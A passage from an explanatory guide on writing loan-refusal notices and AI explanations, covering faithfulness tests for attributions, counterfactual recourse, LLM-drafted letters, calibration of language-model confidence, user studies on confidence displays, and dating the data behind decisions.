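The counterfactual gives the woman a target, which the principal reasons don't. But it leaves out missed payments, which contributed most to the decision. Barocas and colleagues describe a worse case, in which a decision depends largely on something a person can't change, such as race, while the counterfactual highlights something she can. She would then believe that the result had been under her control.

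### Checking that the reasons are the real ones

A lender can't easily check whether an explanation is faithful to the model, because the model doesn't store the reasons for its output. The lender has to change the inputs and watch the output, which means choosing which inputs to change and what result would count as showing that the explanation is faithful.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show how much depends on those choices. They analyse eight published tests and use three of them to demonstrate the problem:

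- **Infidelity** uses the shares to predict how the score will change when the inputs change, and measures the average squared error. Lower is better.
- **Sufficiency** keeps only the factors the explanation names and measures how much of the score disappears. Lower is better, since the named factors should be enough to produce the score.
- **Comprehensiveness** removes the named factors and measures how much of the score disappears. Higher is better, since the score should depend on them.

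Shanklin and colleagues build a model with four yes-or-no factors that gives a score of 20 when all four are present. Removing factor 1 alone lowers the score by 12, factor 2 by 3, factor 3 by 2 and factor 4 by 1. They compare three explanations of the score of 20, each ranking a different pair of factors highest.

| Factors ranked highest | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
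|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Infidelity and sufficiency rank the two explanations in opposite orders, even though the model behaves reasonably in that adding a factor never lowers its score. The explanation that ranks factors 1 and 2 highest does better on infidelity because it perfectly predicts the effect of removing any single factor. But if only those two factors remain, the score falls from 20 to 1, so the explanation that favours factors 2 and 3 does better on sufficiency.

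Shanklin and colleagues argue that a list of factors doesn't make a definite claim until somebody decides how to read it, so disagreement between the tests doesn't mean that any of them is bad. "Factors 1 and 2" could mean that the score would fall without them, or that they are enough to produce the score by themselves. These claims need different tests. An explanation is faithful only if its claim is true, but which claim it should make depends on its purpose.

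This is persuasive, but it lets a lender cheat by waiting for the results and then choosing a test that its explanations pass. Even honest developers can choose a test that favours their explanations, because, according to research that O'Shaughnessy cites, data scientists have no reliable rule for choosing between explanation methods that disagree, and often favour the one that fits their intuition. A lender should therefore write down what its notices will claim, and how it will test that claim, before generating any.

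For the loan, the lender might claim that missed payments and card use together account for the refusal, and it can test this both ways. Replacing her values for those two factors with average ones lowers the estimate to 0.11, well under the limit. Keeping her actual values for those two and making everything else average gives 0.22, which is still over the limit. The claim therefore holds on both readings.

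A counterfactual is easier to check than a list of reasons because it is a single claim about one changed file, and the lender only has to run the model on that file. The check has to use the real model because some software explains a complicated model by fitting a simpler one to imitate it, and an explanation that is true of the imitation can be false of the original. The withdrawn 2022 federal circular also warned that explanations from such approximate models might not be accurate enough for Regulation B.

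### How a bank proposed to choose

Researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo published a procedure for generating adverse action notices in 2022, and the bank later applied for a patent on it. The procedure groups related features into understandable factors, so that several measures of credit history become one reason. It then takes an approved applicant as the baseline, uses the Shapley method to divide the difference between that applicant and the refused one among the factors, and names the factors with the largest shares. Shanklin and colleagues examine two of the choices in this procedure.

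An applicant close to the approval limit is fairly clearly a better starting point than the strong applicant in the bank's illustration, who had a favourable value (the 75th percentile) on every factor. Shanklin and colleagues favour an applicant near the limit because the notice should explain why the lender refused the application instead of approving it, and a consumer wants to know where she fell short of qualifying. One of the two methods in the official commentary makes a similar comparison. The bank's procedure already allows this starting point, so the change needs no new mathematics.

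Effects that arise only when two factors occur together are harder to express as separate reasons. In their example, the score is the log-odds of default (the logarithm of the odds). A short credit history and high card use together raise it by 4, but neither raises it alone. Late payments raise it by 3 and recent credit inquiries by 2.5, whatever else is in the file. The Shapley method splits the 4 equally, giving 2 each to credit history and card use. A notice with room for two reasons would therefore name late payments and inquiries, and omit the combination that raised the score most.

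But correcting the card use alone would lower the score by the full 4 points, more than correcting either of the factors named in the notice. If the card figure is a reporting error, the applicant loses her best chance of approval because the notice gives her no reason to check it.

Shanklin and colleagues show that the obvious remedy, ranking each factor by how far the score would fall if that factor alone were better, can also fail. Suppose a model adds a penalty if either of two factors is bad, and an applicant is bad on both. Improving only one leaves the penalty in place, so the penalty counts toward neither factor's rank, and the notice omits the cause. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that neither rule is right in general and don't offer a replacement.

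A lender could reasonably run both rankings and check where they differ. The second ranking needs only one extra run of the model for each factor. If card use has a small share but correcting it would have reversed the refusal, it belongs in the notice, even as a fifth reason.

### What the applicant can change, and at what cost

Even a faithful reason may be of little use to the person who reads it. Barocas and colleagues argue that both principal reasons and counterfactuals depend on rarely stated assumptions: that a change in a feature corresponds to something the person can do, that the lender's data show which changes are large or small, that the rest of the person's life can be ignored, and that the model will stay the same and behave simply.

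If the woman's card limit is 4,000 euros, she owes 3,400 and could follow the advice about card use by paying off 1,000, which would bring it down to 60%. She could also ask the card company to raise her limit to 5,700 euros, which would bring her card use to about 60% without reducing her debt. If she moves to a cheaper flat to save the 1,000 euros, her time at her address starts again from zero. The counterfactual didn't show that this counted, so she could follow the advice exactly and be refused again.

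Barocas and colleagues give a similar example with income and length of employment. A man who changes jobs to earn more resets his length of employment, so he may still be rejected. If he waits for a raise instead, both his income and his length of employment increase, and he may need less extra income than the explanation stated.

The difficulty of making a change also varies from person to person. Some applicants could find 1,000 euros this week, and others would need a year. The lender's data show how card use varies among its customers, but not how hard it is for this woman to reduce hers. A change that helps someone get a loan may also harm them in other ways. For example, someone might stay in a job with poor health insurance because he read in a letter that he should increase his length of employment.

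Lenders retrain their models regularly, so by the time she has paid off the money, 60% may no longer be enough. Wachter and colleagues suggested treating a counterfactual as a promise that the lender must keep even if the model has changed. Her chances also may not improve steadily as she moves toward the target, and going past it could hurt them. For example, a model could learn that people with two to four years in a job are good risks and those with five or more are not, so an applicant who waited too long would be worse off. Lenders also set the interest rate, and the quickest route to approval may lead to an expensive loan.

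Some of these problems have partial solutions. The lender can state what must stay the same, build a model in which lower card use never raises the risk, and say how long its offer will stand. The lender's power to choose which counterfactual the applicant sees is harder to address. Several true ones are usually available, and the lender might pick the one most useful to her or the one that leads to the most profitable interest rate, and she couldn't tell which it had done.

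To choose the right counterfactual for an applicant, the lender would have to know about her health, family and plans, which is more than most people want to tell a bank. It could instead show her many counterfactuals and let her choose, or give her a tool for trying out changes. Barocas and colleagues expect lenders to resist either option once it reveals too much of the model. They argue from reasoning and examples, and don't measure how often people follow such advice and fail. But a writer can easily act on their argument by never presenting a counterfactual as the only way to get the loan.

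### Which forms people understand and prefer

The wording of a counterfactual greatly affects what people can do with it. In a 2024 experiment, VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues showed 252 American adults a series of loan refusals with explanations (*Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions*). Half the explanations gave a single target for each feature, such as an income of 854 dollars. The others gave a range, such as 412 to 1,013 dollars, and guaranteed approval to anyone inside the range on every feature. The researchers also varied the format, using a table, sentences or number lines.

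Participants then answered 12 questions in which they picked the change most likely to get an application approved, predicted the outcome of a new application, or identified which feature of an approved application could worsen least before the application was rejected. People who saw ranges got 9.24 right on average, and people who saw single targets got 5.46. They also rated their own understanding higher (18.33 against 13.49 out of 25). Presentation had no clear effect on understanding, though people shown number lines finished in 6 minutes and people shown sentences took about 8.

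The gap comes partly from the test's design, because a range gives people more of the information they need to predict whether a slightly different application would pass. Of the 125 people given single targets, 45 said they had judged by how close an application came to the target, which is a poor guide to what a model will do. Real applicants face the same difficulty, though, since hardly anyone will hit 60% exactly. "60% or less" is therefore better than "60%", as long as the lender has also run the model on the lower values.

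An explanation can give people a goal, such as "Your income needs to be above 42,000 dollars", or tell them what to do, such as "pay off your car loan". Singh, Dourish and colleagues (2021) call the second kind directive in *Directive Explanations for Actionable Explainability in Machine Learning Applications*. They gave 54 people 15 loan cases and asked them to rank three explanations for each: one with only the goal, one that added a specific action, and one that added a general type of action, such as reducing debt. Participants ranked the specific action first in 49% of the 810 rankings, the general one in 26% and the goal alone in 25%.

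However, the participants were playing the loan officer, so these figures show what people would like to send rather than receive. Their preference also depended on the reason for refusal. When the reason was low income and the suggested actions were a promotion, a new job or a second job, many participants found the advice condescending or impolite. "Telling someone to get a better job is easier said than done," one wrote. The researchers had taken the suggestions from ordinary financial advice websites, so people seem to mind such advice more when it comes in a letter of refusal.

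Some of the same researchers later built a questionnaire for judging how useful an explanation is to somebody who wants a different result. Singh, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *An Actionability Assessment Tool for Explainable AI*, ask people to rate seven statements:

1. The information is clear and easy to understand.
2. It helps me understand the reasons for the decision.
3. It is relevant to my personal circumstances.
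4. It is socially appropriate.
5. It allows me to identify and correct misunderstandings of my situation.
6. It allows me to identify at least one feasible action.
7. It allows me to break an action down into explicit steps.

They tried it out in two studies with 165 people in all. In one, participants chose the more actionable of two explanations. They tended to choose directive explanations over counterfactuals, and counterfactuals over descriptions of a typical case. In the other, different participants rated the same explanations with the questionnaire. For loans, directive explanations scored significantly better than counterfactuals on only two of the seven statements, those about reasons and explicit steps. Scores for finding a feasible action did not differ significantly, perhaps because most people can work out for themselves how to lower a debt.

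The fifth statement is closest to the woman's problem, and directive explanations and counterfactuals didn't differ significantly on it either. But the participants were imagining themselves as loan applicants and had no real records that could be wrong, so their ratings measure how correctable a mistake felt rather than whether anyone found one.

State and colleagues asked experts on the GDPR to judge explanations of a credit refusal from the position of a bank's legal adviser. Nine completed a questionnaire and six gave interviews. They saw charts of each feature's contribution, both for the model as a whole and for one applicant, along with tables of counterfactuals and pairs of if-then rules. The experts found these hard to understand and short of information, and the researchers couldn't conclude that any one method complied with the GDPR. The experts' views on whether an explanation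 was legal depended closely on whether it would let a person exercise her rights.

Nine experts can't establish what the law requires, and the researchers designed the study before the Court of Justice ruled in CK's case. But the explanations came from standard software with short descriptions attached, much as a busy lender might send them out. The experts also gave similar answers for an applicant the model had rightly classed as high-risk and one it had classed wrongly. This is worrying if an explanation is supposed to help an applicant notice whether the model classed her correctly.

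### Three letters

Here are three ways of writing to the woman about the same refusal. The bad letter is the most complete:

> Following automated assessment, your application does not meet our criteria. PD 0.23 (threshold 0.20). Feature contributions: delinquencies +0.07; revolving utilisation +0.05; residential tenure +0.03; income −0.02.

Every figure in the letter is true, but to understand them she would have to know that PD stands for probability of default, that a delinquency is a missed payment, and that a plus sign counts against her. Even then, she couldn't learn from the letter how many missed payments the model had counted.

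The passable letter is much easier to read:

> We have refused your application for a loan of 8,000 euros. The main reasons are:
>
> - missed payments
> - high use of your credit card limit
> - short time at your current address

This would probably satisfy Regulation B, but without a count of the missed payments she has no cause to question them.

The good letter adds the facts behind the reasons:

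> We have refused your application for a loan of 8,000 euros. Our computer model estimated a 23% risk that you would not repay, and we do not lend if the risk is above 20%.
>
> These facts raised the estimate most, in order of importance:
>
> 1. Our copy of your credit file shows two missed payments.
> 2. You are using 85% of your credit card limit.
> 3. You have lived at your current address for less than a year.
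>
> If you had been using 60% or less of your card limit, and everything else had been the same, we would have approved this loan. There may be other ways to qualify. We sometimes change our model, so we cannot promise approval if you reduce your card use to that level and apply again.

She remembers one missed payment, so the word "two" in the letter helps her more than all the decimals in the bad letter. From "our copy", she can also see that the lender is using a document that might differ from the credit bureau's current version. She would still need the date of that copy and somewhere to send her objection.

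The counterfactual comes after the reasons so that it doesn't take the place of the missed payments, and it gives a range because a single target is harder to use. The letter doesn't tell her to stay where she is living or find a better job. No experiment has tested this particular wording, but a writer can put a few questions to any draft:

| Question | Bad letter | Passable letter | Good letter |
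|---|---|---|---|
| Would she use these words herself? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Can she compare each reason with her own papers? | No | No | Yes |
| Can she tell which reason counted most? | Only from the decimals | No | Yes |
| Can she tell in which direction each one counted? | Only from the signs | Yes | Yes |
| Does she learn of a change that would have been enough? | No | No | Yes, for card use |
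| Is she warned about the limits of that advice? | No advice given | No advice given | Yes |

The second question matters most to someone with a wrong entry in her file. It is also the easiest to forget, because a letter reads more smoothly without figures.

### When a language model drafts the letter

A lender can have a language model write the letter from the table of shares. This makes readable text easy to produce, but it adds a second way for the explanation to be unfaithful to the credit model. Even if the shares describe the model correctly, the letter may misdescribe the shares.

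For example, a language model might write, in the style of a bank, "Your recent missed payments and unstable housing suggest that you are under financial strain." The table doesn't show that the missed payments were recent, that her housing is unstable or that she is under strain. The credit model used only how long she had lived at her address, which the draft turned into a judgement about her life. If she complained about this reason, the lender would have to defend something it hadn't used in its decision.

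The lender should therefore choose the reasons and figures first and use the language model only to word them. A simple program can confirm that every number in the draft matches the file. Somebody also has to compare the draft with the list of reasons and delete anything extra, including adjectives. A fixed template can't introduce invented details and may work just as well for a short notice with three reasons.

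A language model is more useful when the applicant writes back. She might ask what would have happened if she had borrowed 6,000 euros, or explain that she can't pay off her card this year. The language model can turn her question into a changed application, have the credit model score it, and report the result. If it answers from general knowledge about credit, its advice may be sensible in general but wrong for this lender. The exchange would let her choose among counterfactuals herself, but it has both drawbacks that Barocas and colleagues describe: she tells the lender more about her life, and each answer reveals a little more about the credit model.

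For the man buying a used car, the system that judges the price also writes the reasons, and there is no table of shares behind them. If he asks why the price is fair, it generates more text, which may cite the low mileage whether or not the mileage affected the answer. He can test this crudely by asking again in a new conversation, with the mileage doubled and everything else the same, and trying each version several times because answers can vary. If the system still calls the price fair, the mileage probably wasn't the reason.

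## Saying how confident the system is

The letter to the loan applicant gives a 23% risk that she would not repay, which is a forecast of what a borrower will do. If the man buying a used car asks his AI system how sure it is that the price is fair, he may also get a number, such as 85%, but this is an estimate of whether the system's answer is right. Both numbers are easy to misread, and even someone who reads one correctly can use it only if they have a better option when confidence is low.

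### What the 0.23 means

The 0.23 describes a group of applicants. Even if it is accurate, it doesn't show whether this applicant is one of the 23 in 100 who would default.

The 0.23 is an estimate of her risk, but she might think it means the lender is 23% sure of its decision, or 77% sure if she subtracts. Under the lender's rule, the refusal is right if her risk, calculated from accurate data, is above 0.20. The 0.23 doesn't measure how likely that is, because the model calculates it as if everything in the file were true. If the bank's mistaken entry had raised the estimate to 0.60, the refusal would have looked much safer, even though the file would have been just as wrong.

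The figure of 77 in 100 also applies only to people with the same estimate as hers. Other refused applicants have higher estimates, so fewer of them would have repaid.

The lender has trouble checking the figure. To find out whether 23 in 100 such applicants default, it would have to lend to some of them and wait. It refuses everyone above 0.20, so its repayment records are mostly for safer customers, plus any riskier ones it accepted under an older limit. Its estimate for her is therefore partly an extrapolation from those records.

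### Calibration and how to measure it

A system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. A single answer is either right or wrong, so researchers can only check calibration across many answers.

The usual measure is expected calibration error. A researcher sorts the answers into groups by stated confidence, finds the gap in each group between the average confidence and the share of right answers, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

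error = sum over groups of (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |share right − average confidence|

Suppose the car buyer's system answers 100 questions. It states 90% confidence on 60 of them and gets 75% of those right. On the other 40 it states 60% and gets 55% right. The calculation is:

0.6 × |0.75 − 0.90| + 0.4 × |0.55 − 0.60| = 0.09 + 0.02 = 0.11

So its stated confidence is off by 11 percentage points on average. The groups are necessary because overconfidence in one group can cancel out underconfidence in another when everything is averaged together. If the system had got 80% of the first group and 75% of the second group right, its overall accuracy and average stated confidence would both have been 78%. But it would still have been overconfident in the first group and underconfident in the second, with a calibration error of 0.12.

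A calibrated figure can still be useless. If a tenth of all applicants default, a lender could put every applicant's chance of default at 0.10. These estimates would be perfectly calibrated, but they wouldn't help the lender decide whom to refuse. A second measure, discrimination, shows how well confidence figures separate right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher figure than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 50% and perfect separation scores 100%. The car buyer, who has to judge one particular answer, needs good discrimination above all.

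### How good are a language model's own figures?

A credit model learns from past loans, and the lender can adjust its estimates if they turn out too high or too low. A language model's confidence is harder to measure. The simplest way to get a figure is to ask the model for one. A developer can also use the probabilities the model assigned to the words of its answer, or ask the same question many times and count how often the answer stays the same.

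*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) compared the confidence ratings of 11 models with their accuracy on six sets of questions, including trivia, reading comprehension and logic puzzles. On average, the models' confidence was 88% and their accuracy was 79%. They were most overconfident on the hardest questions and often underconfident on the easiest.

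To vary the difficulty without changing the type of question, the researchers also asked the models to guess the age at which a person would die, given the person's sex and current age. The models then estimated the chance that their guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. American life tables give the real chances. On average, the models estimated a 34% chance of being within 1 year, but the real chance was under 10%.

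Models that reason through a problem before answering did much better on this test, with an average calibration error of 0.04, compared with 0.15 for ordinary chat models. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. But the confidence figures were most inflated on the hard questions, where lay users most need a warning.

Stated confidence can also change for reasons unrelated to the answer. In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) told three older models to answer as an expert, a layman, or a person of a particular race, gender or age. The models' stated confidence shifted along stereotyped lines while their accuracy stayed the same. So if the car buyer tells his system to answer as an experienced mechanic, he may get a higher confidence figure but no better an answer. The researchers reduced overconfidence by asking for the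 confidence first and then, separately, for the answer.

### How people read confidence

In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight American chatbot users aged 16 to 29 and showed them mock-ups of confidence displays. Some took a percentage to be the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or how closely the answer followed its source. One thought high confidence meant that the system had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. Several switched between readings during a single interview.

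A sample of eight young people can't show how common each reading is, but the readings lead to different behaviour. Someone who takes 85% to mean "already checked" probably won't check further, while someone who takes it as a 15% chance of error may do so if the question is important.

Most chatbot answers come with no confidence figure, so people judge from the text how confident the system is. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people do this in experiments with 301 Americans. In the first experiment, 122 people read a model's answers with its normal explanations and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal probabilities, which participants couldn't see.

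On multiple-choice questions, people generally overestimated the models' accuracy. Their discrimination between right and wrong answers was about 60%, not much better than guessing, while that of the models' internal probabilities was 75% to 78%. The probabilities therefore contained useful information about the models' errors that was missing from the explanations.

In the second experiment, the other 179 people saw explanations that opened with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Some explanations were long, some were short, and some consisted only of the answer and the opening phrase. People were more confident when the opening phrase expressed more certainty. They were also more confident when the explanation was longer, although longer explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

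The wordings in this experiment were unrelated to how likely the model was to be right. Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the ratings for which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In those ratings, people's estimates were more accurate and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. This is good evidence that a system could improve people's judgement by hedging when its internal confidence is low. However, it is a simulation, because no participant used a system that hedged reliably. Real users might learn to rely on such a system more than these results suggest, or they might get used to the hedges and stop noticing them.

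### Choosing a format

| Format | Example | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage | "85% confident" | Short, and easy to compare between answers | Leaves open what it is a percentage of |
| Frequency | "Of 100 answers like this one, about 85 are right" | Names the group it counts | Longer, and needs real records behind it |
| Words | "I'm not sure, but..." | Easy to read and fits into a sentence | People disagree about what the words mean |
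| Colour or highlighting | Red shading behind doubtful words | Points to the part to check | Some readers find it distracting |
| General warning | "AI can make mistakes" | Needs no estimate for the individual answer | Is the same for right and wrong answers |

Most of the people Warren and colleagues interviewed preferred percentages to labels such as "high confidence" because percentages seemed more exact. A few objected that a percentage is vague unless somebody explains where it comes from.

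The researchers then ran an experiment with 5,151 American adults, each of whom saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about gardening, physics or the dose of a blood pressure drug. The answer was right or wrong, and came with a confidence percentage (85% for high, 30% for low), a label, a more prominent label in a bubble, a list of sources, a list of sources with confident or doubtful wording, or nothing extra.

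Participants rated high-confidence answers as only slightly more accurate than low-confidence ones, at 3.77 and 3.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, averaged over the displays that showed a confidence level. A reader who took 30% literally would expect the answer to be wrong, so most participants either missed the display or gave it little weight. Plain labels led to slightly more trust than percentages did. Once participants learned whether the answer was right, the type of display no longer affected their trust, but they lost more trust in the chatbot when a wrong answer had been shown with high confidence than with low confidence.

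Since each person saw only one answer, nobody could learn from experience whether to believe the 85% figure. The experiment also measured opinions about the chatbot, not whether people followed its advice. The results show that first impressions barely depend on the format, which is a reason to choose the format that is hardest to misread.

A frequency is probably the clearest way to state the system's confidence. "Of 100 applicants with this result, about 23 would not repay" is hard to mistake for a statement about how much of the file is accurate or how sure the lender is. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* that advice on communicating health risks has long favoured such counts. They add that chatbots are a difficult case, because people can ask them anything and nobody has reliable counts of how often a given question leads to harm. None of the experiments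 described here tested frequencies for an AI system's confidence, so the argument for using them rests on their clarity.

People respond when a system expresses its confidence in words, but small changes in wording can affect how much. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced people's reliance on wrong answers more than an impersonal phrase about uncertainty did.

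Phrases expressing confidence can also be less reliable in some languages than in others. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) had three models from 2024 answer the same 7,494 questions in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin, with a phrase expressing certainty or doubt in each answer. When the best of the three, GPT-4o, used a strong phrase such as "I am 100% sure", it was wrong 11% of the time in English and between 15% and 18% in the other languages.

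The researchers then recruited bilingual people, 45 for each language except Mandarin, and showed them hard geography questions with only the opening words of a model's answer. Participants chose between relying on the answer and looking it up. They relied on strongly worded openings 66% of the time in English and 79% in Japanese. GPT-4o hedged far more often in Japanese, which follows the norms of the language, but participants also relied on hedged answers more in Japanese than in English. Multiplying error rates by reliance rates, Rathi and colleagues estimate that people would rely on a wrong answer about 7% of the time when GPT-4o sounded certain in English, and about 12% in Japanese. These estimates are rough because the two rates come from different questions. Still, a lender that sends letters in several languages would do better to translate "23 in 100" than "fairly likely".

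### Marking doubt in words, arguments or whole answers

A chatbot's answer often contains several claims, and the system's confidence may vary between them. A single figure for the whole answer doesn't show this. More detailed confidence information seems likely to help people find the weak part, and Villavicencio and colleagues tested whether it does.

In one study, 192 American graduates answered eight hard medical questions after seeing a language model's answers, half of which were wrong. Before giving their own yes-or-no answer, participants could follow the model's links or search the web. A quarter saw no sign of uncertainty. The rest saw a bar with a single score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each argument for or against it, or the text with uncertain words shaded red.

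| Uncertainty shown for | Right AI answers accepted | Wrong AI answers accepted | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83% | 52% | 66% |
| The whole answer | 77% | 55% | 62% |
| Each argument | 82% | 52% | 65% |
| Each word | 89% | 57% | 65% |

The differences in the last column were not statistically significant, so no display clearly helped or harmed accuracy. Red shading increased overall agreement with the model from 67% to 73%. Acceptance of right answers and of wrong answers each rose by about six points, so the shading made people more likely to agree but no better at spotting errors. People may have agreed more because most of the text was unshaded and looked safe by comparison. The shading is also a rather poor guide to whether a statement is true, since a model may give a word a low probability only because it could have used a synonym.

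People who saw the diagram clicked on links for 32% of the questions, compared with 56% among those who saw no uncertainty information, and they also searched the web less. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people used the diagram as a substitute for checking. The single score didn't reduce clicking or searching, and only made people slightly less sure of their own answers.

The researchers showed the scores as the model produced them, without correcting for overconfidence, to imitate what a current chatbot might display. One participant noticed that the system's certainty "did not always match the quality of its answers". The results therefore apply to uncalibrated scores, and well-calibrated ones might work better. The study was also only large enough to detect medium-sized effects, so it could have missed a small benefit.

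### General warnings

Chatbots often show a notice such as "AI can make mistakes" under every answer. The notice is true, but it can't help anyone decide which answers to check. In an experiment with 500 American adults, Zhou and colleagues tested whether fuller warnings work better.

One group saw only the usual notice. The others first read cards describing particular risks of language models, each with an example conversation and an explanation of what was wrong with the reply. The cards covered either general risks or risks specific to health, with or without an account of how the models work. Everyone then saw the same five health conversations and answered questions about their trust in AI systems for health information.

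The cards lowered average trust from 3.13 to 2.73 on a scale from 1 to 5, and the health-specific cards lowered it more than the general ones. But they didn't significantly change people's confidence in deciding when to rely on a language model, which was 3.97 with the usual notice and 3.85 with the cards. Explaining how the models work didn't significantly change trust or confidence.

The participants' comments suggest why. Many wrote that they should be careful and verify important information, but few said what they would verify or how. Participants who already knew more about AI did feel more confident in their decisions after reading the cards. Those who knew the least started with the most trust, and their trust fell the most.

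The experiment didn't measure whether people made better decisions, and a person can feel sure about when to rely on a system and still be wrong. Because the comparison group saw the usual notice, the results also don't show whether that notice has any effect by itself.

A warning is more useful if it gives a reason for doubt that the reader can act on. *Explainability + Trust*, design guidance from Google's People + AI Research (PAIR) group, uses the example of a running app that suggests a route after 6 pm. It advises against a message that says only "Be careful on your evening run" and recommends adding that the app has no data on street lights. The runner can then use what she knows about the streets, which a figure such as "70% confident" wouldn't prompt her to do.

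### Do confidence figures improve decisions?

Research from before chatbots were common found mixed results. In 2020, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy concluded from two experiments that confidence scores can calibrate people's trust in a model, but that this alone doesn't improve their decisions. Warren and colleagues cite a study in which showing confidence as a number did improve people's performance.

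The evidence that confidence displays calibrate trust in chatbots is weaker than it seems. Displays and wordings change trust, but calibrating it means raising trust in right answers and lowering it in wrong ones. Among the newer experiments, only the selected ratings in Steyvers and colleagues' study show this. Warren and colleagues assigned high and low confidence without regard to whether the answer was right, and the cards in Zhou and colleagues' experiment lowered trust in right and wrong answers alike.

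The evidence on decisions is also limited, but it agrees with the 2020 result. None of the displays that Villavicencio and colleagues tested made people more accurate. Poor scores may be part of the reason, but a calculation with the earlier example shows why good scores might not have helped much either.

Suppose a system marks 60 of its answers as more certain and is right on 75% of them, and marks another 40 as less certain and is right on 55%. A person who accepts every answer gets 45 + 22 = 67 right. If she would be right only half the time on her own, she should accept even the less certain answers, so the confidence figure can't improve her results. If she would be right 65% of the time on her own, she should accept the first group and answer the second herself, which gives 45 + 26 = 71. She gets four more right by using the figure because she is more accurate than the system on the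 second group.

In Steyvers and colleagues' study, people chose the model's answer to multiple-choice questions 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right in 33% of cases, while the model's answer would have been right in 39%. They could have learned from a confidence figure that the model was probably wrong, but not which of the other answers was right.

So the claim holds for people who can't do better than the system, but there is no good reason to extend it to everyone. The car buyer is better placed than somebody facing a medical exam question, because if the confidence figure is low, he can compare the price with similar cars for sale or pay a mechanic to inspect the car. The lender's clerk could use the 0.23 similarly. It is close to the limit of 0.20, so a small error in the file could have changed the result, and he might request a fresh copy before signing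 the refusal.

The figure helps the applicant mainly by showing her how close she was to the limit. An estimate of 23% gives her more reason to question a single entry than an estimate of 60% would, although one wrong entry could have changed the result even at 60%. She also needs to see the limit, because without it she can't judge whether 23% is high or low.

### When to leave the figure out

An explanation should include a confidence figure only if someone has compared it with actual results, because a person who reads "85% confident" will assume the number has some basis. This excludes most figures a language model gives when asked how confident it is, unless the developer has tested them on similar questions.

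The figure should also be left out if it doesn't measure what the reader wants to know. For example, "92% accurate" printed next to the price of an unusual car looks like confidence in that price, even if it is the system's accuracy across all cars. An exact percentage is also too precise when very few past cases resemble the present one. With 20 cases, one different outcome changes the figure by five percentage points, so the records support nothing more precise than "about one in five".

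If the writer knows the cause of the doubt, naming it is usually better than giving a number. A buyer who reads "We found only two similar cars for sale" knows what is missing and what he could look for on his own.

Simply deleting the figure may lead people to rely too much on the answer, though. Rathi and colleagues report that people rely on plain answers, which express neither certainty nor doubt, even more than on strongly worded ones. If there is no sound figure, the answer should say so and suggest a check, for example: "We have not tested how often this system is right about cars like this one. Compare the price with other listings before you buy."

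In the loan case, the lender has a figure from a model built on past loans, and the refusal followed directly from it. It belongs in the letter, but the sentence about a "23% risk that you would not repay" could be clearer:

> Of every 100 applicants with the same result as you, our computer model predicts that about 23 will not repay and 77 will. We refuse an application if the model predicts that more than 20 in 100 will not repay. We calculated these numbers assuming that our copy of your credit file is correct. They do not measure how likely that is.

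The first sentence gives the risk as a number of people, so she can't mistake 23% for the lender's confidence in its decision. The last two sentences are there because a precise number suggests that somebody has checked her file, and nobody had. Before sending this, the lender should find out how many applicants with estimates around 0.23 it has lent to. If there were hardly any, "about 23" should become "more than 20", since the decision depended only on that.

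## Saying how current the data are

The lender's letter now tells the applicant that the lender assumed her credit file was correct when it made its estimate. The lender copied that file 14 months ago, and her bank corrected the mistaken entry 10 months ago, so she could spot the problem herself if the letter included a data-currency statement. Such a statement gives the date up to which the data behind a recommendation are valid, which here is the date of the copy. "Our data are up to date" is not enough, because a system has several dates, which can be years apart.

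### Four dates

| Date | Error if it is old | What the person can do |
|---|---|---|
| When the institution last refreshed her record | The record lacks later payments, moves and corrections | Compare it with her own papers |
| When the model's training data end | The model applies patterns or facts that no longer hold | With a chatbot, check a recent source; with a credit model, very little |
| When the institution last changed the model or its rule | Advice based on the earlier version may no longer work | Ask whether a target still applies before spending money to reach it |
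| When the system retrieved an outside source | The answer repeats prices or rules that have since changed | Open the source and look |

One of these dates can be recent while another is old. The lender could rebuild its model this week and still run it on the 14-month-old file.

Old training data cause a different kind of error from an old file. Suppose the lender's model learned from loans made up to 2021, when interest rates were low. Monthly payments have risen since, so perhaps 30 of every 100 applicants with a result of 0.23 now default, instead of 23. Nothing in the applicant's file is wrong, so she has nothing to correct. She can ask whether the lender has compared its estimates with recent loans, but making that comparison is the job of the lender and its regulator.

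The date of the last change to the model or the limit is more useful to her. If the change came after the letter, the 60% target for her card use may no longer hold. But if the lender raised its limit from 0.20 to 0.25 after refusing her, she could apply again with the same file and get the loan.

Even the date of a record can be ambiguous. A credit bureau passes on what banks report to it, so a copy a lender made yesterday may contain an entry a bank hasn't updated for a year. Similarly, the car buyer's AI system might retrieve a price guide today that was written two years ago. The useful date is the one up to which the contents are valid. If the institution doesn't know that date, the date of the copy is the next best.

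### Dating the applicant's file

Suppose the lender writes to the applicant in October 2026. It copied her file in August 2025, and the bank's letter admitting its mistake is from December 2025. What she can work out depends on how much the notice tells her:

- **"Payment history."** She did miss a payment, so she has no reason to object.
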